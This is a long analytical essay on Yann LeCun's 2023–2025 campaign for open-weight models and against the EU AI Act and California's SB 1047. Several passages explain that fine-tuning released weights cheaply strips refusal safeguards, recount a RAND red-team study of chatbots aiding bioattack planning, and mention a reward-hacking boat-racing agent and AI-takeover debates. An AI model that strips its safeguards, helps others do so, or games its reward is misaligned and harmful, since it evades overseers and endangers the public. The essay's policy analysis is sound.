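# Yann LeCun's campaign for open-source AI and against the regulation of frontier models, 2023–2025

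## LeCun, Meta's Llama models and the case for open weights

Between 2023 and 2025, the French computer scientist Yann LeCun became one of the most prominent defenders of releasing AI models openly. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He argued that open release makes the technology safer, and that laws aimed at the models themselves would give a few companies control of AI. Legislators in Brussels and California were drafting such laws, and LeCun opposed them in interviews and on social media.

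*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), his written statement to a US Senate committee that September, describes his career. At AT&T Bell Labs, which he joined in 1988, he developed convolutional neural networks, a method of image recognition now common in medical imaging and driver assistance. In 2013 he joined Meta, then called Facebook, to create its research laboratory, FAIR, which he directed until 2018. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might escape human control, a fear LeCun called "preposterous".

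### Weights and the release of Llama

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting missing words in text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by further training called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add a language or a skill, or remove safeguards. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. LeCun and Meta usually call this "open source". Strictly, that term means software that anyone may use, study, change and share, and critics dispute whether Meta's licence meets that standard.

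A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can correct it, watch for abuse, ban a user or switch the model off. It can do none of this to copies on other people's computers. Meta lost this control over its first Llama model, which it gave only to selected researchers in early 2023, for non-commercial use. Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that the entire model, including its weights, soon leaked online, and that two US senators wrote to ask whether Meta had been irresponsible.

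In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and this time let almost anyone download it. LeCun described the preparations at the Senate hearing, whose transcript the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a group separate from the model's builders had spent thousands of hours red-teaming it, or trying to make it misbehave to find its faults. Hackers at the DefCon security conference had also tried to break it, and Meta offered rewards for reports of further weaknesses. LeCun presented the earlier, restricted release of Llama as a way to test what people could do with the model, but did not mention that it had leaked.

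The release set Meta apart from its Western rivals. Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME, noted that OpenAI and Google let people use their models through an online interface but not change their inner workings. Meta gathered many supporters for its approach, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Reid Hoffman, the founders of several start-ups, and professors from Berkeley, Harvard and Kinshasa. In their statement, they endorsed opening "today's Llama models" but did not mention later ones.

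LeCun's defence of the policy ran together five claims that need separate answers.

### Few firms should not own everyone's assistant

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun ranked the concentration of power through proprietary AI above every other danger. He argued that people will stop using search engines and ask AI assistants instead, which will in effect store human knowledge. He also argued that no company can build an assistant that every culture and political camp regards as unbiased. He compared the problem to that of the press, which democracies protect by having many newspapers.

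LeCun argued that only a few companies can afford to train a good base model, but a university, a ministry or a small business can afford to fine-tune one. If the few publish their base models, everyone else can adapt them. His examples were a project to adapt Llama 2 to all 22 official languages of India, funded by a founder of the software company Infosys, and a start-up that wanted to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages. He added that the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling what its citizens read.

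This is the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. But if only a few companies can train base models, the supply of open ones lasts only as long as those companies choose to publish them. LeCun told Fridman that Meta lost little by giving the weights away, because it needed the models for its own billions of users anyway and earned its money from advertising and business customers. A company can revise that calculation, and in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he conceded that his job at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

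### Outsiders find the flaws

LeCun told the senators that openness also serves safety, because it lets more people test a model and fix the problems they find. He cited the internet, which runs largely on open-source software such as Linux and Apache, and said open platforms had won there because they were more secure and easier to customise. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, partly agreed. The guardrails on ChatGPT, a closed product, had been easy to get around, and Warner took this as a point in favour of giving a larger number of friendly hackers access.

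The comparison with Linux fails when a flaw needs fixing. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, its maintainers issue a patch that protects the machines that install it. A person who wants to misuse a language model runs it on their own machine and has no reason to install a corrected version. They may also remove the safeguards. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its maker trained it to, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Outside testing can therefore improve the next release without preventing misuse of the previous one.

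Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, proposed a middle way. He thought openness was right for basic infrastructure such as internet protocols, but was less convinced that it suited particular powerful models. A company could let researchers study a model through a controlled interface and still set rules for its use. It could also show outsiders early versions during training, an idea he credited to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Researchers would learn less this way than from having the weights, since the company decides what they may look at and can withdraw permission. But because this access allows some scrutiny, the need for scrutiny cannot by itself justify an irreversible release, and LeCun also has to show that the release does little harm.

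### Current models add little to a web search

LeCun first based that argument on experience. After a Stanford researcher likened the release of Llama to putting a grenade in a grocery store, LeCun told TIME in 2023 that open generative models had been around for several years without any massive use for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of pathogens. His account was accurate, but it covered a short period and models weaker than Llama 2.

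By January 2024 LeCun could cite an experiment, just published by the American policy research organisation RAND, on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers playing attackers. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the ground for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models, in their summer 2023 versions. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member to write an operational plan.

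Four experts in biology and four in security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of the two, so that a plan strong in one respect and hopeless in the other would score badly. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a language model 3.30, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan good enough to carry out.

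LeCun told TIME that current systems do not make it any easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons, which is a stronger claim than the study supports. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the study could have detected only a large effect. The published scores yield a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so a modest gain remained possible. Mouton and colleagues also noted that their volunteers may not have represented real attackers well and that the study's design may have limited the quality of the plans. Either problem could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. They did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they advised continued monitoring because the technology was changing fast.

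One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users fell back on Google. Part of the null result may therefore reflect refusals, which anyone holding a model's weights can train away. Other findings support LeCun's position. The second model answered more freely, and one team said it could easily get round the safeguards, but the teams using that model still scored lowest on average. Three more teams took part outside the main comparison. One, made up of people skilled at breaking safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15, but judging by the logs, it seems to have succeeded by reading scientific papers diligently. The other two, who knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last even with a model's help. The null result therefore seems to reflect a lack of useful knowledge in the 2023 models as well as their refusals.

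The experiment also tested only the planning of an attack, not its execution. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND's public conclusion might overstate a result about planning alone. LeCun found the gap between planning and execution reassuring. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that even 50 experienced engineers with written instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines first, and that laboratory work with pathogens is no easier. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) has since disputed how much protection the need for such practical know-how gives. LeCun overstated his case when he added that nobody had ever used a bioweapon. The RAND report cites a database that lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The median death toll of the biological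 attacks was zero, which supports his broader point that such attacks are rare and hard.

### Wide release keeps the defenders ahead

Evidence about the models of 2023 could not settle what to do with stronger ones. For those, LeCun argued that openness would keep good actors ahead of bad ones. When TIME asked him about attack outpacing defence, he said society could either keep the technology secret and hope that wrongdoers never got hold of it, or open it as widely as possible so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind. He favoured opening it, and said that then "it's my good AI against your bad AI."

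LeCun pointed to Meta's platforms, which use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and other prohibited content. He told TIME in 2023 that automatic systems had caught about 25 per cent of hate speech on Facebook five years earlier and 95 per cent in the previous year. He told Fridman that a foreign propaganda bot would have to get past the AI assistant of each person it targeted, and that the assistant would treat it as spam. He also expected people with good intentions to be more numerous, better educated and better funded than those with bad ones.

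Spam is a favourable case for this argument because every message must pass through a filter that the defender controls. There is no such filter for pathogens, and defending against one can cost far more than making it. According to figures that Mouton and colleagues cite, a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against such a virus can cost over $1 billion. The defender also has to produce the vaccine and get it to people in time. A general advantage in resources helps little if one small group needs to succeed only once. Which side gains from better AI probably differs between fields, and LeCun's slogan provides no way to determine which fields favour the defender.

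TIME's interviewer also challenged LeCun's claim that good AI systems would take down bad ones as police and armies deal with criminals. The interviewer said that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, and that there would be no such monopoly in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that many people have access to very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true in 2024, but by making the comparison he conceded that widely held weapons do harm that the police fail to prevent.

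The argument is more plausible when applied to states. Warner warned that published weights help foreign governments just as they help start-ups, and under questioning LeCun confirmed that the Chinese company Alibaba was offering Llama 2 on its cloud service outside China. In his written testimony, LeCun had argued that American industry would build on open models faster than adversaries could. Ding's research lent this some support. He counted 159 American universities that met a baseline standard for training AI engineers, against 29 in China, and argued that the spread of a technology through an economy matters more than who invents it. On that view, the United States can tolerate some leaks. This reasoning concerns economies, however, and does not apply to terrorists.

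### Intelligence brings no drive to dominate

LeCun's last claim was that people fear a system cleverer than humans would want to take over because they confuse intelligence with ambition. He said evolution gave the urge to dominate to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, baboons and wolves, while orangutans are nearly as clever as people but lack it. AI systems will have the goals their makers give them, he argued, and nobody would build or buy one that wanted to rule.

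TIME's interviewer observed that the people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power, and that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. A more serious reply is that AI could be dangerous without any such urge. A system with a badly chosen goal may do harm because harm is an effective way to reach it, and control over money, computers or its own off-switch would be useful for almost any goal. Ding gave the senators a small example, in which OpenAI had trained a program to steer a boat in a racing game and rewarded it for points. He said the program found that it could collect the most points by crashing the boat, and that this accident happened even though everybody had been trying to do the right thing.

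LeCun accepted that designers would make such mistakes and expected them to fix each one as it arose. He compared this to the development of jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, without a general principle, until people could cross an ocean on two of them. He proposed "objective-driven" AI systems, which would plan each answer to satisfy built-in guardrails, including obedience to humans. He told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, and called it ridiculous to think that one small error would kill everyone.

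At this point in the 2023 interview, TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safer. The industry could learn from those deaths because each crash was visible and limited, and investigators could study the wreck afterwards. LeCun assumes that AI failures will be similar, which his opponents deny. The analogy is also awkward for a defender of open weights, because regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground a faulty type overnight, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

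The safe design did not yet exist either. Kahn reported LeCun's view that language models are not controllable and that users may be able to easily overcome any guardrails placed on them. LeCun expected better systems to replace language models within a few years, but Llama was a language model, so he could not appeal to safe engineering to defend the models Meta was releasing. His case for them rested on their being too weak to do much harm.

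### The limits he accepted

LeCun told the Senate that not every model "can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red-teaming. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted the law to require openness, LeCun said it should neither require openness nor regulate it "out of existence". He said the basic technology should be open, but companies could keep the products they built on it closed.

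In January 2024 TIME asked LeCun whether Meta's policy would remain right as its models approached human-level intelligence, and he first answered yes. Later in the interview he called future systems "a different story", meaning that their risks would have to be weighed against their benefits, but said he would still favour opening them up. He did not name a level of capability at which a company should withhold its weights, or a body that should decide.

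Warner asked whether the public should trust the companies to test their own models. "That's why we have regulations," LeCun told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, citing driver assistance and medical image analysis as products that face rules when they reach the market. But he opposed proposals to license the training of very large models, which he attributed to big companies' wish to shut out open-source rivals.

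## The charge of regulatory capture and the EU AI Act, 2023

LeCun's first big fight over such laws was in Europe. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated uses of AI, banning some and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that also covered foundation models, the general models that other companies build applications on. According to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*, the draft would require developers to manage risks, document their models for the businesses that built on them, and submit the models to independent experts for testing. These duties applied however the model was used. Releasing a model openly brought little relief, because the draft's open-source exemptions did not extend to models, as Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models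 suggested amendments to the AI Act* pointed out.

On 30 June more than 150 people, most of them executives, objected to the draft AI Act in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the EU's other institutions. LeCun signed it, as did the three founders of Mistral, a new French AI company, and the heads of Siemens and Renault. The signatories warned that compliance costs and liability would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They did not mention open source, but they shared LeCun's expectation that AI assistants would replace search engines and shape culture. They accepted that new models needed safety testing and that someone must enforce it, but wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led the drafting in Parliament, told Reuters that they had not read the text carefully and had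 "reacted on the stimulus of a few who have a vested interest" (Mukherjee, 2023).

### Regulating the use or the model

Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of the letter's organisers, told Mukherjee that its main target was Parliament's move "from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach". LeCun made the same objection, arguing that regulators should check products and leave research and general technology alone. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, later explained the distinction by saying that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender or guided bomb built with one is a product. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023) that governments ban malware without regulating the C language, which can be used to write it.

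There are good reasons for the principle. The same model may write a limerick and advise on the dose of a drug, and only the second use is likely to endanger anyone's life. The company that builds the medical product knows who will use it and can test it for that task, but the model's developer cannot foresee every task.

Hinton, Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others replied that companies building applications on a model cannot remove a severe risk that its developer leaves in place. In letters that The Innovator quotes at length, they argued that only the developer knows the model's training data, its likely weaknesses and the design of its safeguards. On cost, they argued that rules for developers would bind fewer than 20 organisations, each with more than $100 million in capital, while rules for applications alone would leave thousands of smaller European businesses to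 manage risks they could not inspect. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* records a comparison with telecoms, in which the foundation model is a kind of wholesale component.

A rule for products also doesn't cover people who use a model without selling anything. Someone who uses a model to plan a crime can be prosecuted, but usually only after the damage. Mensch's comparison with a C compiler is weakest here, because a compiler translates a program its user has already written, while a language model may supply knowledge the user lacks. He said that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules. RAND's experiment, published two months later, gave him some support on biological weapons. But his claim was about the models of 2023, and the principle of regulating products depends on its remaining true of later models.

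Open weights also complicate the reply. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so a duty on the developer can do much good only before release. Even then, someone else can fine-tune the model and undo part of the developer's work.

### The post of 29 October

By October 2023 LeCun had turned from criticising the rules to criticising the motives of the people who wanted them. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the Financial Times. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading firms shape rules to suit themselves and shut out rivals. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because any rule with a large fixed cost favours companies that can spread it over many customers. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, had made this point about the AI Act to Fortune, saying "The Googles of this world, they have an armada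 of lawyers," while a start-up might decide not to go ahead, or to do so outside Europe.

LeCun also told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. But the United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, and this did not prevent the later invention of jets.

On 29 October, three days before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun directed the charge at Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He did so in a long post on X addressed to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him as writing that the three were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying".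 LeCun accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of giving the lobbyists ammunition. He warned that if their campaign succeeded, a few companies from the American west coast and China would control AI, with grave consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few*.

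Hassabis answered two days later in a CNBC interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He sorted the risks into three kinds: near-term harms, such as deepfakes; misuse by bad actors; and the long-term problem of controlling systems more capable than people. He said misuse raised questions of "proliferation" and of access to the systems, the points on which he and LeCun disagreed about open weights. He wanted the discussion to begin well before the "eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

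Hassabis and LeCun could not settle their dispute by describing motives. Hassabis may have sincerely feared advanced AI while running a company that stood to gain from strict rules, just as LeCun believed in openness while working for a company that had chosen it. LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of being useful to lobbyists, which was a milder charge than it sounded because it could be true without their warnings being false.

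### Two coalitions

On 31 October Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Mensch and Ng signed it, as did the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Several signatories had spent years criticising companies like Meta. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also signed.

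The statement was more careful than LeCun's posts. Its signatories conceded that open models carry risks, but argued that closed ones do too and warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power. They rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to prevent large-scale harm. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how companies should release open models, so Ressa's and Schneier's signatures don't show that they endorsed Meta's policy. The range of signatories does show that worry about concentrated power extended well beyond the companies that release open models.

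The other coalition formed around Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. On 30 October President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs to the government and commissioned a study of open weights. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani judged the order good news for openness "on paper". But Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, later called parts of it "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024).

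In November the firm sent Biden a letter of protest, which LeCun signed along with the game programmer John Carmack and others. Responding to the worry that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, the signatories asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This was false, because researchers could then explain only fragments of what happens inside a large model. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely quotes the researcher who led Google DeepMind's work on the problem as calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim. Carmack also admitted it was wrong and said he had not proofread the letter. LeCun's signature is hard to reconcile with his view, reported that year, that language models are not controllable.

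### France, Germany and Italy resist

The European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, were negotiating the final text of the AI Act in Brussels. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Marcus called this the "obvious and correct compromise" because it would spare small companies like Mistral the heaviest burden.

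On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three largest EU economies circulated a paper opposing the two tiers outright. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) adopted LeCun's principle almost word for word, placing the risks in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's abilities, limits and test results, but would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code of conduct. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament was asking for.

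Mistral's part in this drew suspicion. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reported that Cédric O was leading its lobbying. O was a Mistral co-founder, an ally of President Macron and, until the previous year, the minister responsible for digital policy. Tegmark publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on his old portfolio. O had also helped organise the June letter, which lists him only as a former minister, whereas the Mozilla statement gives his affiliation as Mistral. He argued that rules for foundation models could be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty". Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies, although governments that wanted European rivals to OpenAI may not have needed much persuading. Besides Mistral, the main beneficiary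 was the German firm Aleph Alpha.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. LeCun welcomed press reports of broad exemptions for open-source models but complained that the rules for foundation models had been "added late in the text".

Marcus, in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, called this a "flagrant lie" and traced the first such rules to a French proposal of May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. Marcus has the stronger case on the general duties. LeCun had signed a letter against Parliament's version in June 2023, so he could hardly have thought they were new in December. The most charitable reading is that he was comparing the deal with the Commission's original text of 2021, which had no such rules. The upper tier, for the largest models, was a late addition that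 negotiators worked out in the autumn of 2023, but it was not a last-minute surprise, because the three governments were attacking it by name three weeks before the deal.

### What the Act requires

The final Act became law in 2024 and uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Under Article 53, the developer of any such model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of an open model is exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and if its weights and architecture are public, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

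The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes such risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test and red-team the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

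Two models of the sizes Meta has released show how this works. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model processes. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a twelfth of the threshold. Under a fully open licence, the developer of a model this size would owe a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The largest Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

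6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, so the developer would have to meet all four general duties and the four for systemic risk, regardless of the model's licence.

Meta may not qualify for the open-source exemption even for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence.

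The Act does not ban open release of models of any size, so it falls well short of the outcome LeCun described, in which regulators would have put open-source AI "out of existence". His argument is stronger on the duty to reduce systemic risks. A company with a closed model can meet this duty partly by monitoring users and blocking abuse, but a company that publishes the weights must reduce nearly all of the risk before release, and a strict regulator could conclude that no amount of work is enough. Others thought the law was too weak. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that it should have required red-teaming and safeguards for every foundation model, including those below the threshold.

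In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers an accepted way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act itself, whose duties for new models took effect that August. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

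### Who lobbied for what

LeCun's charge of regulatory capture fits the US debate better than the EU one. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is a classic way for incumbents to keep competitors out. Altman added, though, that the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects.

OpenAI sought less regulation in Europe. Perrigo reported in TIME in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the law proved too hard to comply with, though he soon took this back. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use. If the leading American firms were trying to capture the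 AI Act, as LeCun's accusations implied, they were doing so by arguing for a principle he shared, and which suited the makers of closed models as well as it suited Meta.

The final rules put the heaviest duties on the largest models, including those of OpenAI and Google, and only light duties on small open models, so they do not look like the work of firms trying to shut out rivals either. Ringe's point about fixed costs still applies to a start-up that grows past the threshold. A House of Lords committee, which had nothing to sell, also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in Britain, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

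Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for weaker rules in 2023, presenting themselves as Europe's alternative to the large American AI companies, and their lobbying had the most visible effect on governments. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and launched its most capable model without releasing the weights.

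## California's SB 1047 and the comparison of critics to a cult, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate. The bill required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. It applied to anyone doing business in California, so no leading American developer could easily have avoided it. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, and the legislature passed an amended version at the end of August.

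### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. That compute threshold was ten times the EU's. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June that no existing system would qualify.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of a "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, except for trade secrets and details that could endanger the public. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the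 model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

The bill's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting, with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but the bill excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If LeCun was right that models added little to a web search, this exclusion would have protected their developers.

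If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus damages. The court would judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

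### How Wiener narrowed it

An early draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. This was hard to meet because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. By July the bill instead required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the final text required "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law.

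The version that the Senate passed in May set no minimum training cost. It also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so progress would have brought smaller and cheaper models under the law each year. Wiener removed that clause and added the $100 million minimum, which regulators could adjust only for inflation. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a journalist broadly sympathetic to open models pointed out that falling computing costs might eventually make the law ineffective.

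Wiener also gave up his plan for a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The legislature kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which reserved one seat for the open-source community and could approve changes to the compute thresholds. One opponent wrote in From the New World that the division was gone "in name only".

### What happens when a stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Using the same rule of six operations per weight per token:

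6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Understanding AI put the price of 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 at roughly $100 million, so this training run costs about $120 million and the bill covers the model. The company publishes the weights. A stranger then fine-tunes them on 100 million tokens of examples in which a chatbot complies with dangerous requests:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At the same price, that costs about $600. Under the bill, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The stranger used one fifty-thousandth of that computing power, so they would not be a "developer" and would have no duties under the bill, although criminal law would still apply.

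The company would still be responsible for taking reasonable care, before release, that altered copies, which the bill called derivatives, would not pose an unreasonable risk. If a stranger's altered copy were used to attack a power grid, a court would ask whether the company had tested how easily people could remove the safeguards and what the model could do without them. The company would not be liable merely because the attack took place.

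A drafting error complicates this. The legislature defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning stayed under the compute threshold but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a copy fine-tuned for $600. The exclusion would have given the company little protection, because its safety plan had to address any later modification of the model, including the removal of safeguards.

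To cross the threshold, the stranger would have to fine-tune the model on 5 trillion tokens, a quarter of the number used in the original training, at a cost of about $30 million. They would then be the developer of a new covered model, responsible for its safety plan, tests and audits. The first company would no longer be responsible for the new model as a derivative of its own, but it would still have to address in its safety plan the possibility that someone might use its model to create another.

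The shutdown duty would not cover the stranger's copy in either case. It applied to training and to copies "controlled by a developer", and the company does not control a copy on someone else's machine. Cloud companies had a separate duty to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but a $600 job uses far less than that.

### An end to open releases?

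In June LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) also reports his warning that start-ups and university researchers could not do without open models. He said Meta would survive but "AI start-ups will just die", which he called "pretty apocalyptic". In a 12 July post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he praised an argument by Andrew Ng and said the bill "would essentially kill open source AI".

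Some of his allies objected to provisions the bill did not contain. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that its "kill switch will devastate the open-source community", but by late July the text already limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz told people that developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. Lovely pointed out that under the bill's express terms "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, and that the firm had recently invested in Li's start-up.

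Ng had two better objections. He repeated that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the general technology, and he told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply. Wiener, who had spoken at the same event, said, "My goal is not to shut down open source."

The duty concerning derivatives was a bigger threat to open models than the shutdown duty. As Understanding AI explained, Meta probably can't stop strangers from removing its models' safeguards, so its lawyers might conclude that it could comply safely only by withholding the weights. The article compared the duty to asking truck manufacturers to certify that nobody would ever fill a truck with fertiliser and diesel and blow it up. A model that helps attackers may help defenders more, and it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count that benefit in its favour.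 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted that it might stop some releases and thought that any release it stopped, including Meta's, should be stopped.

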